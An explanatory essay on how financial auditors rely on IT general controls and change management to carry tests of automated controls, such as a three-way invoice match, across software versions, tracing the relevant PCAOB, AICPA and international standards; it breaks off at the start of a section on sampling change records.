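# IT General Controls over Change Management as Assurance across System Versions

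## What general controls are and why auditors rely on them

IT general controls apply to a company's computer systems as a whole. They cover how programs change, who can access programs and data, and how the systems run from day to day. Financial auditors examine these controls, even though they calculate nothing in the accounts, because the software that does the calculating keeps changing, and an auditor who visits a few times a year can test only a few of the versions that ran. General controls are the main reason for treating a test of one version as evidence about the others.

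### What an audit concludes

A company's management prepares its financial statements, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on them. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for audits of listed companies. Under *AS 1000*, the PCAOB's standard on auditors' general responsibilities, the opinion is about whether the statements as a whole are fair "in all material respects". An error is material if it is big or important enough to matter to an investor, so an auditor can properly approve accounts that contain small mistakes.

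Before signing, the auditor needs reasonable assurance, which the PCAOB describes as high but not absolute. The auditor obtains it by reducing audit risk, the risk of giving the wrong opinion on materially misstated accounts. AS 1000 sets no percentage for how low that risk must be, so the auditor uses professional judgment to decide.

Larger US listed companies get an audit opinion on their internal control over financial reporting as well as one on their financial statements. Internal control over financial reporting is the set of processes that gives reasonable assurance that the statements are reliable, and the PCAOB's *AS 2201* covers how to audit it. The opinion on internal control applies to a single date, normally the end of the year. The financial statements cover the whole year, and an auditor who relies on a control in auditing them needs evidence that it worked for the entire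 period of reliance. This difference matters for software because a program that was right on December 31 may have been wrong in May.

### Testing balances and testing controls

To check whether a company has correctly stated what it owes its suppliers, an auditor can examine the dates, amounts and terms on a selection of invoices, or compare the total with what the year's purchases would predict. Auditors call these tests substantive procedures. They can also test the controls that are supposed to keep the number right. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2301*, good evidence that controls work lets the auditor do less substantive work, but every significant account still requires some.

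If the order, the delivery record and the invoice exist only as database entries, comparing them with one another proves little unless the entries were protected from tampering. The PCAOB accepts that in such cases auditors may be unable to design substantive tests that are sufficient by themselves, and it then requires them to test controls.

The PCAOB does not let an auditor conclude that controls work just because the balances contain no errors. A year without a wrong payment might only mean that no supplier sent a wrong invoice. The auditor has to test the control directly, checking both whether it would work if it operated as designed and whether it did operate that way. Asking people is never enough on its own, and the PCAOB ranks it as the weakest method, followed in increasing strength by watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again.

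### A purchasing system with one important check

For example, a manufacturer buys parts from several hundred suppliers. For each purchase, its purchasing program stores the order, a receipt that the warehouse enters when the goods arrive, and the supplier's invoice. The program compares the three before it releases a payment, and blocks the payment if the quantities or prices differ or if a record is missing.

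Accountants call this check a three-way match. It is an automated application control, meaning a check built into one program. The IT Governance Institute's *IT Control Objectives for Sarbanes-Oxley* (2004) is a guide for companies adapting to the 2002 US law that required managers to assess their internal control every year. It gives simpler examples, such as a check digit that detects a mistyped part number and an automatic comparison between the number of transactions that left the ordering system and the number that reached billing.

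Auditors like automated controls because they need few tests. A clerk who compares paper documents may be less careful on some days than others, so the auditor has to look at many days. A program that applies the same rule to the same data gives the same answer each time. The IT Governance Institute's figures were 30 to 50 tested occurrences for a daily manual control and "only several" for an automated one. These are rough figures from a guide that was recommending automation, and they apply only if adequate security and program change controls support the automated check. The PCAOB attaches much the same condition when it treats automated controls as generally lower in risk. The Journal of Accountancy's *IT and the Audit* (2001) added that an auditor who has found an automated control working should consider further tests of whether it still does.

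The condition matters because a program keeps working the same way only while its code and settings stay the same. After a change, it does the new thing just as consistently. If the change breaks an automated invoice match, every invoice with the kind of error it no longer catches will get through, whereas a clerk's occasional mistakes let through only a few.

This company makes 400 software changes a year. Most have nothing to do with the match, such as a new field for supplier addresses, a faster report, or a security patch for the database. Some alter the match on purpose, and a few might alter it by accident.

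### How a change reaches the live system

A company that writes or modifies its own software usually keeps at least three copies of a system. Programmers write changes in the development copy, and other staff try them out in the test copy. The production copy processes real orders and payments.

Suppose the purchasing department wants the program to accept deliveries up to 2 percent over the ordered quantity, because screw suppliers don't count exactly. Someone files a request and a manager approves it. A programmer writes the new rule in the development copy and passes it to the test copy, where purchasing staff check that it does what they asked for and that the old functions still work. Someone authorized to approve the release does so. Then somebody other than the programmer moves the new version into production, a step called migration.

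That last handover is an example of segregation of duties, which means that no one person can both write a change and put it live. *Considerations for Understanding General IT Controls* (2021), an appendix to the risk assessment standard of Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), lists segregation of duties alongside testing and approval as a typical control over changes.

Suppose the programmer mistakenly makes the new rule treat a missing receipt as a difference of zero. Invoices for goods that never arrived will then pass. A tester who tries only the new feature, by entering a delivery that is 1 percent over, will see the expected result and sign the form. Repeating the old cases, including the one with no receipt, would reveal the error, but the signed form may not show whether the tester repeated them.

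### The three families of general controls

Change management, the process just described, is the first family. It also covers developing new systems and converting old data when a company replaces a system. Its best-known purpose is to stop bad or unauthorized changes, but the PCAOB's *AS 2110* also lists failure to make necessary changes as a risk. For example, if the manufacturer starts buying in a second currency and nobody updates the match, the check can stop working.

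Access controls determine who can reach programs and data. They include passwords, approval of each user's rights, prompt removal of people who leave, and tight limits on administrator accounts. The AUASB identifies four layers where a company may need them, which are the application, the database beneath it, the operating system and the network. The lower layers are easy to overlook because ordinary users never see them. But someone who can write directly to the database can insert a false receipt, and the match will then pass the invoice as designed.

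Controls over computer operations keep the systems running properly. They cover scheduling and monitoring automatic jobs, making backups, and watching for intruders. If the nightly job that brings warehouse receipts into the purchasing program stops halfway, the match will compare invoices with incomplete records.

How many of these controls a company needs depends on its software. For a simple commercial package, the AUASB considers tests of application changes not applicable, and the auditor would only verify that the company has no source code installed. A company that cannot alter the program has few program changes to control. The manufacturer, with its 400 changes, needs many more controls.

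### How the match depends on them

The AUASB staff publication *ASA 315 and the Auditor's Responsibilities for General IT Controls* (2022) uses a three-way match to show that relying on an automated control can depend on more than one general control. In one case, the auditor tests the match and the control that stops privileged users from making unauthorized changes to it, and both work. However, nothing prevents unauthorized access to the database holding the usernames and passwords of the people who are allowed to change the match. An intruder could use these to pose as an authorized person. The auditor may therefore be unable to rely on the test of the match, even though the match passed.

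The auditor may be able to resolve this by reading the system's logs to see whether anyone did change how the match operates. That helps only if the logs are complete and the same intruder could not edit them. Where no such alternative exists, the AUASB staff warn that the auditor may be unable to rely on any automated control in the affected application, or on the reports it generates. One failure can have this effect because many application controls depend on the same few general controls.

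General controls cannot replace the match, though. The AUASB staff say they are not precise enough to deal with misstatements on their own. A login screen keeps strangers out of the purchasing program, but it doesn't stop an authorized clerk from entering the wrong amount. General controls also don't make a program correct. If the match ignored missing receipts from the day the company installed it, excellent change management might preserve the error for years, so somebody still has to test the match itself at least once.

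### Deficiencies and material weaknesses

Auditors grade control failures using exact definitions. Under PCAOB rules, a deficiency exists when the design or operation of a control does not allow staff, in the normal course of their work, to prevent or detect misstatements on a timely basis. The manufacturer would have a deficiency in design if it had no rule requiring changes to be tested before release, and a deficiency in operation if it had the rule but the team skipped the tests.

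A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will not prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. If even one exists, the auditor cannot conclude that internal control is effective. A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but important enough to merit the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting.

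Under PCAOB standards, the severity of a control deficiency depends on whether a misstatement could happen and how large it could be, not on whether one occurred. An auditor might therefore report a material weakness at a company whose accounts are entirely correct, because its programmers can put their own changes into production. Conversely, a control can count as effective despite an occasional deviation, when it did not operate as prescribed. Another control may also compensate for a weak one. If the manufacturer's accountants reconcile every large supplier's statement each month, closely enough to catch a material error, poor change management might remain a lesser deficiency.

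### Why not just re-test the match?

The alternative is to test the match again after every change. With 400 changes and about 250 working days in a year, the average version of the company's software lasts less than a day. A proper test needs several invoices to cover cases such as a missing receipt, a wrong price, a wrong quantity, a part delivery and a second invoice for the same order. If each test covers ten cases and takes an auditor half a day, including the write-up, testing this one check would mean running 4,000 cases and spending 200 working days a year. If the company has 30 such automated controls, it would need 24 full-time auditors for this work alone. They would also have to test each version before the next replaced it, or have the company rebuild old versions with the settings and data used at the time.

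An auditor could re-test only after changes that affect the match, but would have to identify them from the company's own change records. Those records may omit a change. They may also fail to show that a change affected the match. For example, a repair to a shared currency routine may alter the match even if the request doesn't mention the match.

Or the company could automate the re-testing by running the ten cases before each release, as many software teams do. This is a good idea, but it leaves the auditor with questions about change management. The auditor now needs to know that the tests ran every time, that nobody could release a change without them, and that the ten cases were the right ones.

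To rely on the match without testing each version, the auditor has to know four things. The match must have worked when someone tested it directly. Every later change that reached production must have gone through the change process, including any that nobody mentioned to the auditor. The process must have been good enough to catch a change that broke the match. And nobody can have bypassed the process by altering the program, its settings or its data. Auditors usually check this by examining a sample of the year's changes, and under certain conditions the PCAOB lets them carry the original test result into later years.

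A file with a request, an approval and a signed test form is decent evidence that people followed the steps, but much weaker evidence that their tests would have caught the missing-receipt error. The auditor may have tried the match on only one version, yet the versions in between all paid real invoices. Auditors of an AI model face a similar difficulty if its developer keeps updating it after they leave. They too must decide when evidence about a process supports a conclusion about a version nobody tested.

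## How auditing standards came to rely on general controls

The rule that lets auditors test a program once, and afterwards test the controls over changes to it, developed over more than thirty years. Much of it came from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), whose Statements on Auditing Standards (SAS) covered audits of all US companies until the PCAOB took over standards for listed companies in 2003. In these statements, the AICPA reasoned from how computers work and cited no figures on how often a well-controlled change breaks something.

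### Testing programs in the 1960s

Many early auditors of computerized companies compared the documents going into the computer with the reports coming out, and if the two agreed, they saw no need to know what the program did. In 1968 the AICPA published *Auditing & EDP* (electronic data processing), which Davis (1968) wrote with a task force of accountants. The book has one chapter on this method and another on running test transactions through the company's program. Auditors could learn more about the program from test transactions, but only about the copy they ran, so Davis included advice on obtaining and controlling the company's program.

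Davis wrote that a program "performs exactly as written", and later standards build on the same idea. But Davis also warned that errors in large programs can go undetected for months or years. One payroll program worked well for several years, then failed on name changes for two newly married employees whose records were next to each other in the file. A test with ordinary records would presumably have passed in any of those years.

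Davis listed unauthorized and incomplete program changes among the sources of error. Correcting a faulty program would begin with a formal request. Once it was approved, staff would write, test and approve the change. Davis wanted the requesting department to give written authorization for changes to stored data, such as pay rates or credit limits, and then to receive a list of all the changes. Such a list can expose a change that nobody requested, which would not appear in a file of approved requests.

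A few years later the large accounting firms had manuals of their own. Touche Ross's *Computer Controls and Audit* (1973) divided the subject into applications, the computer installation and the development of systems. The firm explained that programs now needed more attention because companies were replacing clerks' approvals with rules inside the program, so anyone who could change the program could change what it approved.

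### SAS 3 and SAS 48

The AICPA extended its auditing standards to computers with SAS 3, *Effects of EDP on the auditor's study and evaluation of internal control* (1974). Its existing rules required auditors to study accounting controls but not administrative controls. SAS 3 divided the accounting controls over computers into application controls and general controls. The general controls included procedures for documenting, reviewing, testing and approving programs and changes to them. An auditor who found weak general controls had to consider how they affected the application controls.

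Change management was part of the official method by 1974, but practice lagged behind. EDP Analyzer's *The Importance of EDP Audit and Control* (1977), a trade newsletter issue about a new Institute of Internal Auditors study, complained that companies and auditors still did not widely understand or practice computer controls and audits.

Under standards that the US General Accounting Office (GAO) put into effect in 1980 for audits of the federal government, auditors were to help review new systems and significant modifications as a normal part of their work. This would have brought them much closer to the changes. The GAO admitted that this might not always be feasible, because outside auditors might need a special engagement to do it. The AICPA did not require such reviews in company audits.

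In 1984, the AICPA withdrew SAS 3 and moved its subject into the ordinary auditing standards through SAS 48, *Effects of computer processing on the examination of financial statements*. When planning any audit, auditors now had to consider how the company processed its significant accounting information. They also had to consider whether they needed someone with specialized computer skills. SAS 48 summarized the aspects of computer processing that could affect the audit plan, such as how much of the accounting ran on computers and how long the records stayed available.

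After this change, the standards no longer treated computers as a separate topic. If the purchasing program matches the invoices, the controls over that program are part of the company's controls, and the auditor studies them along with the others.

### SAS 55 and SAS 78

SAS 55, issued by the AICPA in 1988, made it compulsory for auditors to understand the company's control environment, accounting system and control procedures in every audit, and to assess control risk. Control risk is the risk that a company's controls will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement. Auditors did not have to test the controls if they assumed that control risk was at its maximum and tested the account balances more heavily.

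SAS 55 already let auditors who wanted to rely on a computerized control test it at one point in time, and then test the controls over the program's modification and use during the rest of the period. This is the central idea of the modern method. The AICPA's marked-up text of SAS 94 shows that the idea was in the earlier standard, although people often credit it to SAS 94.

SAS 78, *Consideration of Internal Control in a Financial Statement Audit*, took effect in 1997 and changed the vocabulary of the auditing standards. In it, the AICPA adopted the five components of control used by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body whose framework was becoming standard in the United States. The components are the control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. General and application controls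 became the two main groups of control activities over information systems. The AICPA also listed new or redesigned information systems among the events that can change a company's risks.

According to COSO's guidance, general controls over development help an automated check work properly when the company first installs it, and general controls then help keep it working. An auditor who carries a test result forward relies on general controls mostly to keep the check working, because the test already covered whether it worked at first, at least for the cases tested.

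### SAS 94 and the case for less testing

SAS 94, *The Effect of Information Technology on the Auditor's Consideration of Internal Control* (2001), used these ideas to explain why an auditor who has found a programmed control working may test it less. The AICPA reasoned that the control should work consistently unless someone changes the program, and it counted tables, files and other permanent data as part of the program.

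The AICPA also suggested ways to test whether the control continues to work. The auditor could check that changes go through the company's change controls, that the company uses the authorized version of the program, and that other relevant general controls are effective. If a company uses packaged software without modifying it, the auditor could establish that there were no changes.

If a clerk fails to check for a receipt on 5 percent of invoices, an auditor who examines 45 random invoices has about a 10 percent chance of finding no failure (0.95^45 ≈ 0.10). A smaller sample would make the auditor more likely to miss the problem. If a program treats every invoice without a receipt alike, the auditor needs to test only one such invoice for each version of the program.

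They would also provide no evidence about the next version. SAS 94 let auditors replace a large sample of transactions with a small test of the program, plus evidence about changes. The strength of the conclusion then depends heavily on the evidence about changes, and also on whether the auditor thought of the right cases to test. Davis's payroll program treated two name changes differently from all the others for a reason its testers had apparently not considered.

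The AICPA acknowledged some of the limits. IT staff who do not fully understand how an order system processes sales may design a change incorrectly, or they may design it correctly but a programmer may misunderstand the design. The PCAOB later adopted SAS 55, 78 and 94 as one combined standard, *Consideration of Internal Control in a Financial Statement Audit*.

SAS 94 also gives a reason why general controls are not enough on their own. The more indirectly a control relates to a figure in the accounts, the less it may reduce the risk of an error in that figure, and the AICPA classed general controls as indirect.

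If a company's management seems likely to tolerate unauthorized changes, testing a program on one day provides less assurance about other days. Under SAS 94, the auditor can respond by keeping a copy of the tested program and using software to compare it with the one the company runs. This is much more direct than reading approval forms, because it can reveal changes the company never recorded. But if the comparison finds 400 approved differences, someone still has to work out whether any of them affected the control that was tested.

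Evidence also gets weaker with age. An auditor who wants to use last year's test must find out whether the control has since changed in a way that affects how it works. In AS 2201, the PCAOB developed this requirement into conditions for carrying results forward. It also brought SAS 94's list of IT risks, including unauthorized changes, into *Auditing Standard No. 12* (now AS 2110).

Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, many auditors could choose to test balances without examining change records. The Act required an annual assessment of internal control at listed companies, including work on general controls.

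### Catalogues of controls

Auditing standards leave companies to decide how to manage their changes. Several professional bodies wrote catalogues to help with that, for different readers.

The EDP Auditors Foundation published *Control Objectives* in 1977 for specialists in computer auditing. A control objective is a result that controls should achieve, such as preventing unauthorized program changes, and companies can choose how to achieve it. In 1996 the foundation's parent association, now called ISACA, published a successor, COBIT (Control Objectives for Information and Related Technology), for managers and IT departments as well as auditors. Early editions of COBIT treated change management as one process, from requesting a change and assessing its likely effects to documenting it and releasing the software.

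COBIT 2019 is a framework for governing a company's whole use of IT, and directors and senior managers are among its main readers. It has two separate objectives for changes, and a company can meet one well and the other badly. The first covers evaluating and authorizing requests, handling emergencies, tracking progress and closing the record. The second covers testing, acceptance, the move into production and a review afterwards.

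The Institute of Internal Auditors, which writes for auditors who work inside companies, began its Global Technology Audit Guides (GTAG) in 2005. The second guide, on managing changes and patches, was mainly for chief audit executives, who head internal audit departments and have to consider more than the accounts. The guide therefore treats bad change management as a cause of outages and wasted work. Its warning signs are unauthorized changes, unplanned outages, a low success rate for changes, many emergency changes and late projects. These are mostly results, so a company could have a complete set of approval forms and still show several of them.

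The institute's GAIT method, published in 2007, is for managers and auditors who have to decide which general controls matter to the financial statements. GAIT stands for Guide to the Assessment of IT Risk. Instead of starting with a checklist of IT controls, its users start with the accounts and work down. For the manufacturer, they would go through these steps:

1. Identify the significant account, here the amount owed to suppliers, and the ways it could be materially wrong.
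2. Find the key controls that address those risks, including the three-way match.
3. Identify the software functions on which these controls depend.
4. Ask how a failure in change management, access or operations could break those functions, in the program's code, the database, the operating system or the network.
5. Select the general controls that address those risks.

The scope would include tests of changes to the purchasing program but not backups of the marketing department's files. A companion guide, *GAIT for IT General Control Deficiency Assessment*, covers how to judge failures in IT general controls. It updated a 2004 framework that relied on a PCAOB standard the board had since replaced.

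GAIT can help auditors avoid a lot of unnecessary testing, but they have to know how the systems depend on each other. If they overlook the shared currency routine that the match uses, they may leave changes to that routine out of scope.

### The rules in force now

Many countries use standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, or national versions of them. The board's main standard on this subject, ISA 315 (Revised 2019), applies to accounting periods beginning on or after December 15, 2021. It requires reasoning much like GAIT's. The auditor identifies certain controls that matter to the audit, then the applications and other parts of the IT environment that expose those controls to risks from the use of IT. The auditor then identifies these risks and the general controls that address them, evaluates the design of the general controls, and determines whether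 the company has put them in place. Auditors who plan to rely on the general controls must also test whether they worked throughout the year.

The international standard covers settings as well as code. The Australian version, AUASB's *ASA 315 Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement* (2020), explains that a company can enforce its procedures through the way it configures an application. One administrator may be able to raise the manufacturer's delivery tolerance from 2 to 20 percent in a few seconds without any programming, but the change affects which invoices the company pays.

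Auditors go through the chain more than once. *SSA 315 (Revised August 2021)*, the version from the Institute of Singapore Chartered Accountants, describes risk assessment as iterative. If an auditor discovers in October that programmers can reach the live database, the auditor needs to reassess the risks identified in June.

The PCAOB's 2024 technology amendments mainly cover the auditor's own use of software to analyze electronic information. Instead of choosing a sample, an auditor can now compare all of a company's invoices, perhaps 60,000 of them, with the orders and receipts. The auditor in effect repeats the company's match for the whole year, so if that match was broken, the auditor's software can find invoices that the company's program should have blocked. This might seem to make general controls less important.

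But the analysis uses the company's data, so a false receipt in the database will pass the auditor's comparison as easily as it passes the company's. The amendments link the reliability of electronic information to the controls over it, including general controls and automated application controls where they apply. They take effect for fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so companies that use the calendar year will first be audited under them for 2026.

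## Carrying a test result forward to later versions

The manufacturer's auditor tested the three-way match last year and found that it worked. The company has since made another 400 software changes. The auditor wants to use last year's result again, which the PCAOB allows under certain conditions. The PCAOB calls this method benchmarking and the last direct test of the control the baseline.

With benchmarking, the auditor can carry forward the test result for one control in the purchasing system only if that control stayed the same, even if other parts of the system changed. The result doesn't show whether the new version of the system works.

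### The argument for benchmarking

The PCAOB describes the method in paragraphs .B28 to .B33 of AS 2201. Written out as an argument, it has four premises:

1. The control is entirely automated, so it does not generally break down through human failure.
2. The general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations are effective, and the auditor continues to test them.
3. The auditor has verified that this control has not changed since the baseline.
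4. The files, tables, data and parameters that the control reads are intact.

If all of these hold, the auditor may conclude that the control is still effective, without repeating last year's specific tests of how it operates.

The PCAOB presents the point about tables and parameters as a caution, not a formal condition. In its example, a program calculates interest income from a table of rates. Even if the program hasn't changed since last year, it can calculate the wrong interest if someone entered a wrong rate in the table.

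Carrying the result forward saves the auditor only the half day it took to run the ten test invoices. The general controls still need testing every year, and someone still has to look for changes to the match. This work would not be worthwhile for a single control, but the same general controls may support 30 automated controls.

The auditor needs both effective change management and evidence that the match hasn't changed, because good change management still lets approved changes through, and one of those may have altered the match. The evidence that nothing changed usually comes from the company's own systems, such as a log of releases, and the log is weak evidence if programmers can edit it. The PCAOB lets auditors rely on somewhat less evidence that a control is unchanged when the change controls are stronger. If the general controls fail altogether, the auditor can't use benchmarking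 and has to find other evidence, such as a new test of the match.

The AUASB staff advise auditors who rely on general controls to test them every year rather than carry earlier results forward. Otherwise, the auditor would be using an old test of the match, supported by old tests of the controls that protect it, and would have hardly any evidence about the current year.

### Which controls suit the method

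The PCAOB gives three factors for deciding whether a control is suitable. One is how well the auditor can match the control to a defined program. If the whole three-way match is in one module of code, the auditor only has to check that module. If it also uses a shared currency routine and a stored database procedure, the auditor has to check all three, and may not know that one of them exists.

Stability also matters, because if programmers rewrite the purchasing module every month, showing that the match still works after each rewrite could easily take longer than testing it again.

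The last factor is whether the company can produce a reliable report of compilation dates. Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into the form that the computer runs. If the auditor ran the baseline test in June and the program now in production was compiled the previous February, nobody has rebuilt it since the test. The compilation date is useful because the system records it, so it doesn't depend on what somebody wrote in a change request.

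But a compilation date doesn't change when an administrator edits a setting, because nothing is recompiled. A later date doesn't prove that the match changed, either, because a programmer may have rebuilt the module after correcting a screen label. The auditor then has to compare the code or run the test again. Someone who can replace a program may also be able to falsify its date, which is presumably why the PCAOB asks about the report's reliability as well as its availability.

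The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for packaged software when the possibility of program changes is remote, for example because the vendor does not let customers see or modify the source code. The manufacturer could still change the package's settings, and the auditor would still have to consider the vendor's own updates as changes.

### Unchanged controls and changed controls

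If a control has not changed, its earlier test result still holds. The auditor then needs the general controls mainly as evidence that the control's code, settings and data stayed the same. How well the company's testers work hardly matters in this case, because they had no new version of the control to test.

If the control has changed since last year's test, the result applies only to the earlier version. The change records can show that the company tested and approved the new version, but the missing-receipt error could have gone undetected even if every required approval was signed.

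Good change management lets auditors rely on an automated control from year to year only while that control stays unchanged. The PCAOB permits benchmarking only after the auditor has verified that the control is unchanged, so once a control changes, the ordinary requirement to test it directly applies again.

ISA 330, the international standard on responding to audit risks, explicitly covers changed controls. The United Kingdom's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), issues the British version, *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 330 (Revised July 2017)* (2022). That version requires an auditor who wants to use a control test from an earlier audit to find out whether the control has changed significantly since then. If a change affects the relevance of the old evidence, the auditor must test the control in the current audit.

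A system change that lets a company receive a new report, an example the FRC gives, probably leaves the old evidence as relevant as before. A change in how the system accumulates or calculates data does affect the evidence's relevance. For the manufacturer, adding a field for supplier addresses is close to the first example, and fixing currency rounding is close to the second. Many changes will be harder to classify, and an auditor who mistakes the second kind for the first will carry forward a result that no longer applies.

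The company's own tests of a new version are evidence too. The PCAOB lets auditors use the work of company staff who are competent and objective, though less of it as the risk rises. If an internal auditor ran all ten cases on the new version of the match and kept the results, the outside auditor may be able to use them and run fewer cases. Those results are direct evidence about the new version, unlike a finding that 24 out of 25 sampled changes had a signed test form, however carefully the auditor chose the sample.

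### The match over three years

In *Develop an Effective SAP Automated Controls Benchmarking Strategy*, Protiviti consultants Toshkoff and Sacramone use a three-way match to explain benchmarking for companies that run SAP business software. They treat benchmarking as a three-year cycle, and the manufacturer's auditor can follow much the same plan.

Suppose the match now has a price tolerance, a setting that lets an invoice exceed the agreed price by up to 1 percent so that rounding doesn't hold up payments.

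In year 1, the auditor establishes the baseline by first reading the tolerance stored in the system, a step Toshkoff and Sacramone call back-end testing. In front-end testing, the tester then enters transactions as an ordinary user would, including one that should pass and one that should fail. For a $100 order, the program should pay an invoice for $100.50 and block one for $102.

Two invoices are enough to show that the tolerance is on and set to roughly the right figure. They would not reveal the missing-receipt error, and the company will depend on this test for three years, so the auditor runs all ten cases. The auditor also tests the general controls and records the settings and the compilation dates of the match and the shared currency routine.

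In year 2, the auditor tests the general controls again, finds the same compilation dates and settings, and sees no edits in the settings change log, so the old result stands. If these checks take an hour for each of 30 automated controls, the auditor needs about four days instead of the 15 needed to repeat the baseline tests.

Toshkoff and Sacramone think it is enough to review the settings in such a year, as long as the key general controls work. That may be enough for a package that nobody modifies, but the manufacturer writes some of its own code, so its auditor also has to check the program.

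In year 3, purchasing staff ask for a tolerance of 5 percent because suppliers have been raising their prices and they are tired of blocked invoices. A manager approves the request, a tester enters an invoice that is 4 percent too high and sees it pass, and an administrator makes the change in production on May 12. In September the auditor compares the settings with the baseline and notices the difference.

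Every step of change management worked, but the auditor can't carry the baseline past May 12. The match needs a new test, with an invoice 4 percent over the agreed price, another 6 percent over, and the old cases, including the one with no receipt. The company's tester tried only an invoice that should pass. If the edit had accidentally switched off the price check, that invoice would still have passed.

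The auditor also has to ask whether the control is still tight enough. If the manufacturer buys $100 million of parts a year, a tolerance of 1 percent lets through at most $1 million of overcharges, and a tolerance of 5 percent lets through up to $5 million. Suppose the auditor considers a $3 million error material. The match used to be enough to keep price errors below that amount, and now it isn't, even though the program does what the company asked for. The auditor will have to find another control that catches such overcharges or do more work on the balances.

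The company used two versions of the control during the year. Under the FRC text, the auditor considers each separately if they differ substantially. For the opinion on internal control at December 31, the PCAOB does not require the auditor to test the old version, as long as the new one meets the company's control objectives and has run long enough to be tested. But for the financial statement audit, the old version still matters if the auditor relies on the match for January to May. The baseline can cover those months because the control hadn't yet changed.

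Suppose the administrator raised the tolerance on May 12 and restored it on June 20. At the end of the year, the settings and the compilation date would both match the baseline. The auditor could find out about the 39 days at the higher tolerance only from a history of changes to the settings or from the invoices. The FRC suggests asking management about changes and inspecting logs.

The same problem arises within each year, because an auditor who tests the match in September still needs evidence for October to December. The amount of additional evidence the PCAOB requires depends on the risk, the strength of the September evidence, the length of the remaining period and the possibility of significant changes. If the risk is low, asking the company's staff may be enough, even though auditors usually may not rely on inquiry alone.

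### When an unchanged control stops working

A control can stop working even though nobody has changed it. The PCAOB gives the example of an automated control whose designers assumed that a file would contain only positive amounts. If the company begins to post negative amounts (credits), the control is no longer effective.

The manufacturer might have a rule that sends every invoice above $10,000 to a manager for approval. For years, suppliers refund overpayments by check. Then the company starts recording refunds as negative invoices in the purchasing program. A clerk enters a credit of $50,000 that should have been $5,000. Because −50,000 is less than 10,000, the program accepts the entry without sending it to a manager. The accounts now understate what the company owes the supplier by $45,000.

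All four premises of the argument hold here. The rule is automated, the general controls work, nobody has changed the program, and the limit in the table is still $10,000. The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that the control still receives the kind of transactions its designers had in mind. The PCAOB covers this by listing changes in the business among the reasons to set a new baseline. The FRC text requires auditors to consider whether "the lack of a change in a particular control" creates a risk when circumstances have changed.

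Change records won't reveal this problem, because there was no change to record. Repeating the baseline test won't find it either if all the original test invoices had positive amounts. The auditor has to look at the transactions. Sorting the year's invoices by amount would bring the negative ones to the top in a few seconds, but someone has to think of doing it and then add a credit to the test cases.

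### When to set a new baseline

The PCAOB requires auditors to set a new baseline after a period of time but does not fix its length, which depends on the circumstances. Besides changes in the business, the auditor considers how effective the IT control environment is, what changes programmers have made to the programs that contain the control, what other related tests the auditor has done and when, and how serious an error in the control would be. A mistake in the three-way match could affect every payment to suppliers, so auditors have reason to renew its baseline sooner than the baseline for a check on a minor expense account.

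A program's age shouldn't matter if the program hasn't changed, but the auditor never knows this for certain, and the doubt grows over time. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that a relevant change occurs and the auditor's checks miss it. The chance that the baseline no longer applies is then about 6 percent after three years (1 − 0.98³) and about 18 percent after ten. The 2 percent is illustrative, since the PCAOB gives no such figure and the real one would vary a lot between companies.

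The usual interval is three years. Toshkoff and Sacramone call this generally appropriate but acknowledge that the PCAOB sets no timeline. They also recommend a new baseline after any significant change to the settings. So the manufacturer's auditor, who had to test the match again in year 3, would start a new cycle that year.

Under the FRC text of ISA 330, an auditor who relies on an unchanged control must test it at least once in every third audit, so a control tested in 2026 must be tested again by 2029. The auditor should consider a shorter interval, or not relying on old evidence at all, when general controls are deficient or the control has a significant manual element. The rule covers both manual and automated controls, whereas benchmarking is only for entirely automated ones.

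The auditor also can't test every control in one year and then none for two. The FRC text requires tests of some controls in every audit, because these tests also provide evidence about whether the company's wider control environment still works. With 30 automated controls, the manufacturer's auditor might test ten a year. If one of those ten has stopped working for a reason that nobody noticed, the auditor has reason to doubt the earlier results for the other 20.

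Under the FRC text of ISA 330, an auditor who intends to rely on a control over a significant risk must test that control in the current period and cannot carry an earlier result forward. The PCAOB's paragraphs on benchmarking contain no such ban, although an auditor who weighs the consequences of an error may well decide against carrying a result forward. Toshkoff and Sacramone likewise say that high-risk areas such as revenue are typically unsuitable for this approach.

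A fixed cycle is also too predictable. If the auditor always tests the match in the same month of every third year, the company's IT staff will know when nobody will test it. The PCAOB wants auditors to vary their tests from year to year, partly to make them unpredictable, and setting a new baseline early for a few controls would help with that.

These international rules may change because the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) is revising ISA 330. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) asks for comments by December 15, 2026, and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) targets late 2027 for the final text. The board proposes that the new rules apply at least 18 months after that, so they would probably first affect calendar-year companies in their 2030 audits.

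According to the AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper for Australian auditors, the draft clarifies that evidence from a previous period may be appropriate, and that an indirect control, such as a general control, can fail without changing the auditor's conclusion about the control it supports. The second point would make sense for the manufacturer if one programmer had too much access but reliable logs showed that the programmer never used the extra access.

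Another proposal would put more weight on tests of controls. Auditors using ISA 330 must now do some substantive work on every material balance or class of transactions. The AUASB explains that the draft drops this requirement and lets auditors respond to some lower risks with tests of controls alone. An auditor who missed a change to a control might then have no test of the balance to reveal the resulting errors.

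The draft also has new guidance on whether emerging technologies affect how consistently automated controls operate. Benchmarking depends on that consistency. If a program can treat the same invoice differently on two occasions, as some AI systems might, the auditor can't rely on one test of each case, even if the program hasn't changed.

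## How auditors test software changes

The manufacturer's auditor has to decide whether the company controlled its 400 changes this year. Auditors usually test this by picking some of the changes and checking the records for each one. US federal auditors have detailed public instructions for this work in GAO's *FISCAM* (2026), a manual on testing computer controls, and GAO/CIGIE's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which GAO issues with a council of federal inspectors general. The manufacturer's auditor doesn't have to follow either manual but can use much the same steps.

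### Getting the list of changes from production

Most companies track change requests in a ticket system. An auditor who chooses changes to test from the IT department's list of the year's completed tickets can't pick one that bypassed the process altogether, because a programmer who skips the process doesn't file a ticket.

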